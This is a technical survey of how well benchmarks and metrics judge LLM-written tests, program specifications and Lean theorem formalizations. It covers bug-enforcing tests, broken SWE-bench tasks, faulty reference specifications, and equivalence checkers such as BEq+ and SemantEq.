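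Accuracy on held-out oracles is a poor guide to how many alarms a developer would have to check. If 10 of 1,000 tests reach a bug, a 4% error rate on the other 990 produces about 40 false alarms, compared with at most 10 real ones. *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation* (2023) re-evaluated TOGA with EvoSuite on a larger scale. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, report that later evaluations of TOGA found many false positives. TOGA's successor TOGLL, a fine-tuned language model, produced 3.8 times as many correct assertions, but about 25% of its assertions were still false positives. At that rate, if errors are independent, a suite of five assertions would be entirely correct only 24% of the time.

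Models from 2026 can still write poor tests. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that model-written suites accepted only 4% to 44% of correct solutions. They rejected 94% to 98% of incorrect ones, so they would have seemed excellent to an evaluator who measured only rejection. About seven in ten suites ran without trouble but asserted a wrong answer.

The paper also tests a remedy, which is to discard any suite that rejects one program known to be correct. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, the surviving suites rejected at most 5% of correct programs, compared with 58% to 92% without the filter, and they still rejected 83% to 100% of incorrect ones. But if most suites contain a wrong assertion, the filter will leave many problems without a suite. Anyone who has a correct program could also use it to compute the expected outputs directly.

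Differences between models are large. *QTestBench* (2026), which scores tests for quantum programs, gives these acceptance scores:

| Model that wrote the tests | Acceptance score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.37 |

When the benchmark also counted bugs caught, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first, with a bug detection score of 0.80 on naturally occurring wrong solutions and 0.83 on mutants. The two scores were close for every model. This is some evidence that mutants can substitute for real bugs, though it comes from a single set of quantum programming problems.

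### Tests that record what the code does

A generator can avoid false alarms on the current program by reading the code and asserting whatever it does. EvoSuite works this way. Such tests are useful for *regression testing*, which checks that later changes don't break existing behaviour. But if the code has a bug, the tests will assert the buggy behaviour. Language models are often given the code too. Among 20 approaches that *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) surveyed, 75% put the program under test in the prompt and only 30% included a specification.

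Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this preserves a bug. They took 145 past code changes from the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas and injected small faults into the changed code. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a model could write some test that caught it. Claude Haiku 4.5 then saw the old code, the faulty new code and the difference between them, and wrote a test for the changed lines. Running each test on the faulty and the correct version gives four outcomes:

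| Outcome | Faulty code | Correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the fault | rejects | accepts | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Enforces the fault | accepts | rejects | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | accepts | accepts | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | rejects | rejects | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Of the tests that distinguished the two versions, 78% to 87% asserted the faulty behaviour. In one SciPy case, the fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with default settings raised an error, and the generated test required that error. When Charoosaei and colleagues replayed the projects' later changes, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their fault at the end. If a developer later fixes the bug, such a test will fail on the corrected code.

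The procedure favors tests that assert the bug, because the model had up to six attempts to revise its test until the faulty code passed. A test that correctly failed would often have been changed until it no longer caught the bug. The figures therefore describe a common way of using models, in which the code is assumed to be correct, and they may overstate how often a model's first attempt asserts a bug. The model also received no separate statement of what the code should do.

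Konstantinou and colleagues offer less direct evidence, since they asked models to judge assertions rather than write them. They showed four models a correct assertion alongside either the correct Java method or a version with an injected bug. When the prompt included the whole class and its documentation, DeepSeek V3 recognized the assertion as correct 55% of the time if the code was right and 39% if it was buggy. The rates for the other three models fell by 7 to 14 points. The code influenced these judgments but did not determine them. All four models are old by 2026 standards.

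A model may also write tests from its memory of a familiar program instead of from the code it is given. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (Charoosaei et al., 2026) checked for this by changing what programs do and seeing whether the tests asserted the new behaviour or the original one. Across 22,374 program variants, many tests still asserted the original behaviour. This problem is hidden on a well-known benchmark because the original program is correct, so tests written from memory look the same as tests written from the requirement. The same model may copy bugs from unfamiliar code.

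*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that line coverage correlated at least moderately with bug detection when models wrote tests from bug-free code. When models wrote tests from buggy code, coverage wasn't a reliable sign that the tests would catch the bug.

One remedy, used in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), is to replace the code in the prompt with a model-written description of the intended behaviour. In the paper's example, a buggy Java method treats the text "abc" and a `StringBuilder` object holding "abc" as unequal. With the description in the prompt, the generated test expected them to be equal and exposed the bug. On bug-free code, this approach produced about as many compile failures and false alarms as before. It depends on the description leaving out the bug, so an evaluator should check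 the description against the requirement.

### When human-written tests reject correct fixes

Model-written tests can look worse than they are if we assume human tests are accurate. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding models, consists of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the tests developers wrote for their own fix, and engineers screened the tasks for unfair tests.

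OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks, which the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details. One suite for the tool pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that lacks this function fails at once.
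- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description doesn't request. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one problem with a function, but its tests cover three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which were chosen because a strong model kept failing them. Unfair tests are most likely in such tasks. The 82 faulty tasks found are 16% of the full 500, and the other 362 may include more. The audit is also a poor way to find tests that are too weak, because models tend to pass them and those tasks would not have been selected.

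The developers' own fix passes the tests in all of these tasks, so checking a suite against one known correct program would have missed the fault, although that method worked well on HumanEval+. A HumanEval+ problem specifies the function's name and arguments, but a repair to a large project can take many forms. Checking whether the tests allow those forms requires a varied pool of correct programs.

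OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks for closer review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The agents gave weak tests as the main fault for 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers for 9.4%.

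The best models nonetheless reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, so they must have "solved" faulty tasks amounting to at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark. Weak tests explain some of these passes. Memory may explain more, because OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks on SWE-bench Verified that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task didn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it in its reasoning from the project's release notes.

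Tests written specifically for a benchmark may grade solutions more accurately. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks with hand-written checks that aim to grade any valid solution. An independent judge disagreed with the checks' verdict in 1.4% of runs, compared with 32.4% for the tests that SWE-bench Pro inherited from its source projects. The judge can itself be wrong, but the gap is too wide for a modest number of judging errors to explain.

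## Comparing a program specification with a reference specification

Test cases and wrong programs check only a sample of what a specification accepts. If an expert has already written a specification for the same task, called the *reference specification*, an evaluator can try to prove that the generated one agrees with it on every input. The evaluator assumes that the reference specification is faithful to the intent.

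### Two equivalence proofs

Let $P$ and $Q$ be the reference precondition and postcondition, and let $\hat P$ and $\hat Q$ be the generated ones. The evaluator first proves that the two preconditions admit the same inputs:

$$\forall x.\ \hat P(x) \Leftrightarrow P(x).$$

The evaluator then proves that the two postconditions accept the same outputs for every permitted input:

$$\forall x, y.\ P(x) \Rightarrow \big(\hat Q(x,y) \Leftrightarrow Q(x,y)\big).$$

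The second formula starts with $P(x)$ to restrict the comparison to permitted inputs, because two good postconditions can disagree on inputs the program will never have to handle. Suppose the task is to find the leftmost position of $k$ in a sorted array. The reference requires the returned position to hold $k$ and the element just before it, if there is one, to be smaller than $k$. The generated version requires the position to hold $k$ and no earlier position to hold it. These conditions are equivalent on sorted arrays. But on the unsorted array `[20,10,20]` with $k=20$, the reference accepts position 2, because 10 is smaller than 20, while the generated version rejects it, because position 0 also holds 20. Without $P(x)$, this disagreement would make a faithful specification fail the comparison.

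The generated and reference postconditions should be compared only on inputs that satisfy the reference precondition. If the comparison used the generated precondition instead, and no input satisfied it, any two postconditions would count as equivalent.

Each equivalence consists of two implications, and an evaluator may manage to prove only one of them. Each implication rules out one kind of fault, and a useless formula can satisfy it:

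| Proved for all inputs and outputs | Fault ruled out | Useless formula that passes |
|---|---|---|
| $P \Rightarrow \hat P$ | precondition excludes a permitted input | $\hat P$ is `true` |
| $\hat P \Rightarrow P$ | precondition admits a forbidden input | $\hat P$ is `false` |
| $P \land \hat Q \Rightarrow Q$ | postcondition accepts a wrong output | $\hat Q$ is `false` |
| $P \land Q \Rightarrow \hat Q$ | postcondition rejects a right output | $\hat Q$ is `true` |

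Someone who only wants to avoid certifying wrong programs needs $P \Rightarrow \hat P$ and $P \land \hat Q \Rightarrow Q$. Together, these conditions guarantee that every program meeting the generated contract also meets the reference. But a contract that no program can meet can also satisfy both conditions.

### CLEVER and the missing proofs

In *CLEVER*, a benchmark released in May 2025, Thakur, Lee and colleagues give credit for a specification only if there is a complete proof that it is equivalent to the reference. They wrote reference specifications in Lean for 161 of the 164 HumanEval problems, spending an average of 25 minutes writing each one and 15 minutes reviewing it. The model writes its own specification from the English description without seeing the reference, then has to prove the two equivalent. In a separate stage, it writes a program and proves that the program meets the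 reference.

The only problem completed from start to finish was computing the sum of two integers. The reference specification requires the result $r$ to satisfy $r - x - y = 0$, a deliberately indirect form that keeps the model from copying the program out of the specification. In the generated specification, the program returns $x + y$, and a few lines of algebra prove the two specifications equivalent.

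With 600 seconds per problem, the best system, GPT-4o with a proof-search agent called COPRA, proved 3 of its 161 specifications equivalent to the reference (1.9%), although 123 compiled. The score doesn't show how many of the other 120 compiled specifications were unfaithful and how many were faithful but too hard to prove equivalent.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, object that CLEVER's signal is "sparse and hard to interpret" for this reason. Their alternative, COINS, still relies on proofs, but each proof concerns a single test case. A model tries to prove in Rocq, another proof assistant, that the specification accepts each correct output, of which there are about 756 per problem on average. For each of ten wrong outputs, which come from mutants, the model judges whether the specification accepts it and, if so,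 tries to prove that it does. A specification passes if the model proves that it accepts every correct output and doesn't prove that it accepts any wrong one.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest on COINS, at 28.05%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored lowest, at 1.22%, so the measure distinguishes models that would all score near zero on CLEVER. However, the score depends on how easy the proofs are as well as on how faithful the specifications are. When Yang and colleagues tried the right outputs on their own expert-written specifications, the best model completed the proofs for only 50 of 164 (30.5%). A perfect set of specifications might therefore score little more than Gemini did. The wrong outputs can instead inflate the score, because a specification that is too weak passes if the model doesn't notice the fault or can't prove it.

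### VERINA and the fallback to tests

Ye and colleagues released VERINA in the same month as CLEVER, but it handles missing proofs differently. For each of the four implications in the table, its evaluator first has a model attempt a proof. If that fails, the evaluator substitutes values from the task's test cases, typically 5 correct and 12 incorrect. Lean then either decides the resulting statement or searches at random for a counterexample.

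A counterexample shows that the implication is false. If the search finds none, the verdict is only that the implication "might hold". The evaluator marks statements that are too complicated to test as "unknown". Ye and colleagues then report a range, counting the unknowns as failures at the lower end and as successes at the upper end.

OpenAI's o3 did best, with 52.3% of its specifications passing in both directions on a single attempt. The tasks and models differ from CLEVER's, but much of the gap between 52.3% and 1.9% probably comes from the fallback to tests. As Sosso, Arora and Spitters note in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), VERINA's prover rarely determines whether a specification matches the reference. The 52.3% therefore comes mostly from tests, and a faulty specification can pass if no test exposes the fault.

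### LeetProof's 97.4%

A stronger prover can settle most comparisons. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) describes LeetProof, a system that writes specifications, programs and proofs in Lean. For each task, a model drafts a specification with about ten test cases, and a model judge reviews the draft. Random testing then searches for outputs that the specification wrongly accepts. In one example, the task is to decide whether an array is a rotation of a sorted array. The draft requires the array to have this property if the answer is `true`, but sets no condition for answering `false`. Testing finds that the draft accepts `false` as well as `true` for the input `[1,2,3]`.

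Feng and colleagues compared LeetProof's specifications with 188 of VERINA's 189 references. They used an AI prover called Aristotle for the two equivalence proofs, and when it failed they read the specifications themselves.

| Outcome | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 150 |
| Not equivalent because the reference is wrong | 16 |
| Precondition differs but is still reasonable | 14 |
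| Description is ambiguous and both readings are defensible | 3 |
| Generated postcondition is too strong | 2 |
| Generated specification is plainly wrong | 3 |

They count all but the last two rows as matches, giving 183 of 188, which they report as 97.4%. The score would be 80% if only proofs counted, or 90% if the 14 specifications with different preconditions counted as failures and the other judgments stood. The 97.4% figure therefore depends on the researchers' own reading of 33 specifications that their system had written. But the proof-only score would be misleading too, because 38 specifications would fail and the researchers found fault with only 5 of them.

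Random testing caught two of the seven faulty specifications that had got past the model judge. It misses many faults because the random search looks only for outputs that a specification wrongly accepts. Only the ten or so listed test cases can show that a specification wrongly rejects an output. The three plainly wrong specifications were too strong in edge cases that those tests didn't cover. The two postconditions in the row above added extra requirements, such as a tie-breaking rule. Random testing may even encourage this, because it assumes that each input has exactly one right output and flags any specification that allows two.

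### Why faithful specifications fail

Sosso and colleagues ran CLEVER again with three newer agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Claude and GPT-5.4 had an hour for each attempt and Kimi had four. When an agent couldn't prove equivalence, it had to explain why, with an argument or a counterexample. These are Claude's results with the simplest prompt:

| Result of the comparison | Specifications |
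|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 59 |
| Reference is wrong | 66 |
| Both are defensible readings of the description | 22 |
| Generated specification is wrong | 9 |
| Both are wrong | 1 |
| No proof within the time limit | 4 |

By this account, 88 of the 102 failures were false alarms, and almost none happened because a proof was too hard to find. Claude was judging its own work, but Sosso and colleagues inspected its arguments and found them reliable. Provers are still a limitation for weaker models. Across all the proof tasks, Kimi failed or ran out of time in 170 of 805 attempts, compared with 27 for Claude.

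Thirteen problems had a sound reference that none of Claude's specifications matched. In two of them, the reference allows the output in any order, but Claude required the order of the input. Another problem is to find a root of a polynomial. The reference accepts any number at which the polynomial is within a millionth of zero, but the description gives no tolerance, so the models required an exact root. That requirement followed the text, but no program could meet it, because the benchmark also requires the answer to be a rational number and $x^3 + 2$ has no rational root.

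About half of the differences Sosso and colleagues classified (73 of 142) concern inputs at the edges of the domain, such as an empty list or a negative number. Feng and colleagues' 14 reasonable but different preconditions fit this pattern. An evaluator can avoid many of these false alarms by stating in the requirement which inputs are permitted, or can at least report disagreements about preconditions separately.

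Getting the model to guess which reading the reference uses is much harder. When Sosso and colleagues added general guidelines, example inputs and outputs, and test cases to the prompt, the number of Claude's specifications judged defensible rose from 147 to 157, but the number proved equivalent to the reference fell from 59 to 56. They then asked Claude for every reasonable reading of the 105 problems that remained unmatched. Of the 290 specifications it wrote, 15 matched the reference, and these covered 11 problems.

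Across all three prompts, Claude matched the reference on 67 of the 161 problems. It completed up to 59 from start to finish, compared with 1 in the original evaluation. These scores are far higher than those from 2025, but they still greatly underestimate how often Claude's specifications are faithful.

### When the reference is wrong

Better provers reduce false alarms, but they can't prevent a false pass when the generated specification repeats an error in the reference. Sosso and colleagues found three such cases. One CLEVER reference treats a string of digits as both upper-case and lower-case. GPT-5.4 made the same mistake in its specification and proved the two equivalent. The error became apparent only when a later run included test cases.

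CLEVER's equivalence theorem also allows a second kind of false pass. It compares the sets of programs that meet the two specifications. If $S(f,x)$ means that program $f$ behaves as the reference requires on input $x$, and $\hat S(f,x)$ is the same for the generated specification, the theorem is

$$\forall f.\ \big(\forall x.\ S(f,x)\big) \Leftrightarrow \big(\forall x.\ \hat S(f,x)\big).$$

Suppose the reference requires something impossible for input 0, and the generated specification requires something impossible for input 1. No program meets either specification, so both sides are false for every $f$ and the theorem holds, however different the specifications are. Claude proved two such vacuous equivalences. Comparing the specifications separately at each input, as in the two proofs at the start of this section, would catch the difference. Another safeguard is to require a program that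 provably meets each specification, which shows that neither is impossible.

Three audits show how often references contain errors:

| Benchmark | Audit | Faulty entries |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Feng and colleagues: random testing, equivalence proofs and reading | 16 of 189 (8.5%) |
| CLEVER | Feng and colleagues: random testing only | 18 of 161 (11.2%) |
| CLEVER | Sosso and colleagues: agents attempt proofs and people review the findings | 80 of 161 (49.7%) |

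Random testing is cheap. It found 13 of the 16 faults in VERINA in nine minutes, while the equivalence proofs took about eight hours. But it mostly finds postconditions that are too weak, which account for 12 of the 16 faults in VERINA and 16 of the 18 in CLEVER. (One of the other two in CLEVER is a bug in a reference program.)

The agents also found references that no program can satisfy on some inputs. The most common mistake in using Lean, found in 15 references, is writing "and" where the author needed "if … then". For example, the reference for a task with a modulus $p$ requires that $p$ be positive *and* that the result be right, which is impossible when $p=0$. Another 12 references are wrong because of missing parentheses. In total, 48 of the 80 contain mistakes in using Lean, some of them caused by its conventions, such as defining $3-5$ as 0 for natural numbers. Such conventions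 can also make mathematical statements wrong, as when Lean's definition of the inverse of the zero matrix made a textbook theorem false.

Some of these errors affect only inputs that few users would supply, so fewer than 49.7% of the references would mislead someone in ordinary use. But 21 of the 80 misstate the task itself. One describes decrypting a message instead of encrypting it. Another specifies the average of the smallest and largest numbers, instead of the median, for lists of even length.

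The evidence that these 80 references are flawed is fairly strong. The list comes from Claude's diagnoses, and CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted every entry. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose verdicts were not used to compile the list, together flagged the reference in 77 of 81 flawed problems (the 80 plus one with a faulty helper function) and in 8 of the 80 sound ones. The true number could be higher. The audit generally treated a reference as sound if Claude had proved its own specification equivalent and no run had reported a bug, so it could have missed errors that Claude shared with the reference.

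The two CLEVER audits have 14 entries in common but differ on the two problems where the reference ignores the order of the output. Feng and colleagues list these references as too weak because they allow more than one output, while Sosso and colleagues list them as defensible readings. The CLEVER team acknowledged both sets of findings, so even a reference's writers may not settle whether it is wrong.

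Errors in the references can change a score drastically. With the simplest prompt, Claude matched 37% of all the references but 72.5% of the 80 sound ones.

Writing a program and proving it correct often won't expose a bad reference either. Claude proved programs correct for 34 of the 81 flawed problems. This matters for benchmarks in which the model receives a formal specification and has to produce only a program and a proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the largest of these at the time, with 12,504 specifications. Models succeeded on 27% of the Lean specifications, 44% of those in Verus and 82% of those in Dafny, and adding an English description made no significant difference. These rates measure how often models can satisfy the formal text. Success is easier when a specification is too weak and impossible when no program can meet it.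 Reviewing all 12,504 at CLEVER's rate of 15 minutes each would take more than 3,000 hours, and CLEVER's faulty references had passed such a review.

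## Comparing a theorem statement with a reference statement

For contracts, two equivalence proofs settle whether the generated specification agrees with the reference. Theorem statements need a different test because closed statements have no inputs to compare them on. Correct formalizations of the same theorem can differ in variable names, hypothesis order and library definitions. An evaluator comparing a generated statement, the *candidate*, with a trusted reference statement therefore has to decide which differences are harmless.

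### Comparing text and structure

The simplest test compares the text of the two statements. Liu, Zhu and colleagues tried this in *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) on machine-written formalizations of problems from miniF2F (competition problems) and ProofNet (undergraduate exercises). Their percentages imply that exact matching, ignoring spaces, passed 14 of the 122 miniF2F statements that people had judged faithful, and none of the 49 from ProofNet.

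BLEU, a machine translation metric, is more lenient because it counts shared runs of words. But the amount of changed text is a poor measure of the change in meaning. Reordering the hypotheses can change most of a statement's text without changing its meaning, while replacing $<$ with $\le$ changes one symbol and may make the theorem false.

GTED compares structure instead. Lean's own tools first put both statements into a standard form. A program then turns each into a tree, with operators at the branching points and variables and constants at the ends, and finds the cheapest series of edits that converts one tree into the other. If the edits cost $d$ and the trees $T_1$ and $T_2$ have $|T_1|$ and $|T_2|$ nodes, the similarity is

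$$1 - \frac{d}{\max(|T_1|, |T_2|)},$$

and a candidate passes if its similarity exceeds a chosen cutoff. Renaming a variable can be free, which removes one weakness of text matching. But if each edit costs 1 and the larger tree has 20 nodes, changing $<$ to $\le$ still gives a similarity of 0.95.

In the table, precision is the share of passing candidates that are faithful, and recall is the share of faithful candidates that pass. BEq, described below, is a test based on proofs.

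| Test | miniF2F precision | miniF2F recall | ProofNet precision | ProofNet recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.2% | 64.8% | 72.3% | 69.4% |
| GTED | 88.8% | 58.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |
| Definitional equality | 100% | 36.1% | 60.0% | 6.1% |
| BEq | 98.3% | 46.7% | 100% | 16.3% |

GTED's advantage over BLEU is small. It agreed with the human labels on 145 of 205 miniF2F statements, compared with 140 for BLEU, and they tied at 65 of 93 on ProofNet. About a quarter of the ProofNet statements each metric passed were unfaithful. Definitional equality, which doesn't treat $x+y$ and $y+x$ as equal, misses most of the faithful statements. It passed only five statements on ProofNet, so its 60% precision there means little. BEq is almost always right when it passes a statement, but it also misses more than half of the faithful ones.

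### Why provable equivalence is too loose

One way to allow more rewordings is to require a proof that the reference and the candidate imply each other. But this test would also match "5 is prime" with "the square root of 2 is irrational", because a prover can prove each statement without using the other. References are usually true theorems, so with a strong enough prover, the test passes every true candidate.

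The definition of faithfulness in *The Faithfulness Gap* has this problem. It counts a candidate as faithful if the candidate is provably equivalent to nearly all the formalizations that competent mathematicians would accept. The paper presents the version of the extreme value theorem with swapped quantifiers as an error, but this definition makes it perfectly faithful, because both it and the correct version are provable. The paper's method gives the prover 30 seconds per query, so it can detect such an error only when the prover fails to find an existing proof in that time.

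Li and colleagues measured how often a strong prover exploits this looseness. They took 511 pairs of statements labeled "equivalent" and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to prove each statement from the other. A review, prompted partly by the results, reclassified 104 of the pairs as non-equivalent. When the prompt didn't restrict the proof method, the model's proofs compiled in both directions for 45 of those 104 pairs (43%).

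### Limiting the prover

Qi Liu, Xinhao Zheng and colleagues introduced BEq, which is meant to allow rewording but not independent proofs of the two statements. To test one direction, BEq assumes one statement as a theorem, without proof, and looks for a proof of the other. It first tries `exact?`, a Lean command that searches for a single known fact to finish the proof. If that fails, a language model writes a proof using only eleven basic commands, or *tactics*, such as applying a theorem, rewriting with an equation or splitting a statement into parts. The proof must mention the assumed statement by name. BEq then repeats the test in the other direction.

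For example, suppose the reference states that if $a>0$ and $b>0$ then $ab>0$, and the candidate lists the two hypotheses in the opposite order. To prove the candidate, BEq introduces $a$, $b$ and the hypotheses, then applies the reference to them. In 2024, Murphy and colleagues also used proofs of equivalence to compare statements in Euclidean geometry.

BEq's verdict depends partly on what its language model happens to write. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, replaced the model with fixed strategies that run on an ordinary processor, and called the result BEq+. In each direction it makes up to three kinds of attempt. These simple cases show what each one is for:

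| Attempt | Assumed statement | Statement to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Use the assumed statement directly | if $a>0$ and $b>0$, then $ab>0$ | if $b>0$ and $a>0$, then $ab>0$ |
| Match the conclusions, then derive the missing hypotheses | if $n \ne 0$, some prime divides $n+1$ | if $n>0$, some prime divides $n+1$ |
| Establish the assumed statement's conclusion, then derive the new one | if $f$ is strictly increasing, $f(0)<f(1)$ | if $f$ is strictly increasing, $f(1)\le f(0)$ is false |

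In the second row, $n$ is a natural number. BEq+ applies the assumed statement and then has to prove $n \ne 0$, which follows from $n > 0$.

To test BEq+, Poiroux and colleagues built ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 candidate statements of ProofNet exercises. Each has a reference statement and a human label for whether the candidate matches the English. BEq+ had a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 48.3%. Using only `exact?` and requiring the proof to use the other statement gave 100% precision and 30.9% recall. The recall of BEq+ fell from 62.5% when the reference had fewer than 115 characters to 29.6% when it had more than 165, probably because longer statements have more parts to match.

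### Proofs that ignore the other statement

BEq+ seldom passes an unfaithful candidate, but limiting the tactics doesn't prevent every false pass. In an example from Poiroux and colleagues, the reference concerns the Gaussian integers, the numbers $x+yi$ where $x$ and $y$ are ordinary integers. It states that if one ordinary integer divides another among the Gaussian integers, it also does so among the ordinary integers. The candidate states only that if $a$ divides $b$, then $a$ divides $b$. BEq+ counts the reference as derived from this tautology, but a tautology contributes nothing to a proof, so Lean must have proved the reference without it.

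A proof script can name the other statement without the final proof using it, so checking for the name isn't a sufficient remedy. Li and colleagues describe a reference which states that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space have disjoint open neighbourhoods. The candidate states only that two closed sets with an empty intersection are disjoint. When BEq+ derives the reference from the candidate, its script cites the candidate to show that the sets are disjoint. But Lean gets this fact from the reference's own hypothesis, and a library theorem proves the rest. The proof that Lean builds from the script therefore doesn't contain the candidate's name.

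*AIProver* (2026), which trains a model to write formal statements, raises the same concern about BEq+. If automation can prove the reference by itself, any statement implies it, so BEq+ accepts a special case of the reference as equivalent to it. BEq+ gives a single yes or no, but *AIProver* records the two directions separately and gives half credit if only one succeeds. During training, this rewards a candidate that is slightly too weak more than an unrelated one. But an unrelated candidate that is easy to prove would also get half credit, unless the evaluator first checks whether automation can prove it without the reference.

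### The four steps of SemantEq

Instead of limiting the prover, Li and colleagues define which steps can turn one statement into another. Two statements are *SemantEq* if a chain of permitted steps leads from the first to the second and another chain leads back. There are four kinds of step:

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rearrangement | if $A$ and $B$, then $C$ | if $A$, then if $B$, then $C$ |
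| Rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" from the library | $\frac{1}{90}\sum_n a_n$ | $\sum_n \frac{a_n}{90}$ |
| Change of variables | for every real $x$, $P(x)$ | for every real $y$, $P(2y)$ |
| Structural weakening | $A$ and $B$ | $A$ |

The second row comes from a competition problem about the average of 90 sines. The chain uses two library equations to move the division inside the sum, and it doesn't require a proof of the trigonometric result.

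The first two kinds of step are reversible, but a change of variables or a weakening can lose information. In the third row, we can recover the original statement by setting $y = x/2$ and rewriting $2(x/2)$ as $x$. If the variables were integers, this would fail for odd $x$, because "for every $y$, $P(2y)$" would cover only even numbers. In the fourth row, no chain leads back in general, because the weakening drops $B$. Weakening is still useful when, for instance, a candidate lists the same hypothesis twice, because one chain can add the extra copy and the other can remove it.

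No step lets the prover add a true but unrelated claim. Li and colleagues prove this for chains that don't use library rewrites. For example, "every natural number is at least 0" is logically equivalent to the same statement with "and every natural number equals itself" added, but no such chain leads from the first to the second.

The proof doesn't cover chains with library rewrites. Some library equations hold only under certain conditions. If the prover can use any theorem to establish those conditions, a rewrite can connect any two statements that the library proves equivalent. The programs that apply the definition therefore need further checks.

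### Checking the finished proof

Li and colleagues' first program, SemantEq-Eval, searches for chains without a language model. Before the search, it checks for independently provable claims. Afterwards, it inspects the *proof term*, the fully explicit proof that Lean builds from a script of tactics and checks with its kernel. To test these audits, Li and colleagues assembled 100 non-equivalent pairs and removed each audit in turn.

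| Audit | What it is meant to catch | False passes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | an added claim that is provable by itself, such as "and $2+2=4$" | 19 |
| Proof-term grading | a library theorem that supplies the result instead of rewording it | 8 |
| Explosion check | a proof that derives a contradiction, from which anything follows | 3 |
| Replay | steps that still finish the proof when the assumed statement is missing | 2 |

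The program passed none of the 100 pairs with all four audits, and 35 without any of them. BEq+ passed 54. It passed all 18 pairs in which one statement had an extra claim, and 13 of the 14 in which the candidate was an unrelated true fact.

The 54 does not estimate BEq+'s usual error rate. Li and colleagues built half of the pairs to trigger known weaknesses, and the other half includes all ten BEq+ false passes they had found on the ProofNetVerif test set. The experiment shows what each audit contributes, but a benchmark of ordinary model output better shows how much the audits matter in practice.

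### Results on ProofNetVerif, before and after relabelling

The ProofNetVerif test set has 1,452 pairs, of which 1,303 compile on the version of Lean that Li and colleagues used. They reviewed the pairs with the label "equivalent" and changed 102 of those labels, which cut the number of equivalent pairs from 471 to 369. They report results for both sets of labels:

| Labels | Test | Correct passes | False passes | Precision | Recall |
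|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SemantEq-Eval | 242 | 0 | 100% | 51.4% |
| Original | BEq+ | 230 | 8 | 96.6% | 48.8% |
| Revised | SemantEq-Eval | 242 | 0 | 100% | 65.6% |
| Revised | BEq+ | 228 | 10 | 95.8% | 61.8% |

SemantEq-Eval's recall rose by 14 points although it passed the same 242 pairs. The review also favored SemantEq-Eval. For 88 of the 102 changes, Li and colleagues reviewed the pair because SemantEq-Eval had failed it in every configuration and their second program, described below, had not certified it in both directions. Removing such pairs from the equivalent set can only raise SemantEq-Eval's recall. A person made every final decision, but nobody reviewed the pairs labeled "not equivalent".

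The original labels are therefore the safer basis for comparing the two tests. On those labels, SemantEq-Eval correctly passes 12 more pairs than BEq+ and falsely passes none of the 832 non-equivalent pairs, so its better precision doesn't depend on the relabelling. However, Li and colleagues know of one false pass on the separate validation set. SemantEq-Eval is also slower. On a set of equivalent statements, it averages 30.5 seconds per pair, compared with 6.3 for BEq+.

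Some of the original labels were clearly wrong. Two of the relabelled candidates state that a certain space is not locally compact, which is false because the space is compact. Other labels changed because Li and colleagues ask whether a candidate makes the same claim as the reference, while ProofNetVerif's labels record whether it matches the English exercise.

These questions have different answers for an exercise in Walter Rudin's analysis textbook, which asks for a proof that a lower bound of a non-empty set is at most an upper bound. The reference states this for partial orders, in which some elements may not be comparable. Four candidates state it for total orders, which is what Rudin means by an ordered set. Li and colleagues relabelled all four from equivalent to non-equivalent because the reference is more general. The original label is better for judging whether a candidate matches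 Rudin's intent.

A single reference can thus penalize a faithful candidate for making a different choice, or reward one that repeats an error in the reference. ShadowBench, another 2026 benchmark that Li and colleagues discuss, avoids relying on one formalization. For each problem, a language model drafts several auxiliary statements and experts review them. A candidate gets full credit if it implies each auxiliary statement and the auxiliary statements together imply it. But each new problem needs its own set of auxiliary statements, and making them true doesn't by itself prevent the prover from proving an implication without using its assumptions.

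### What a failure means

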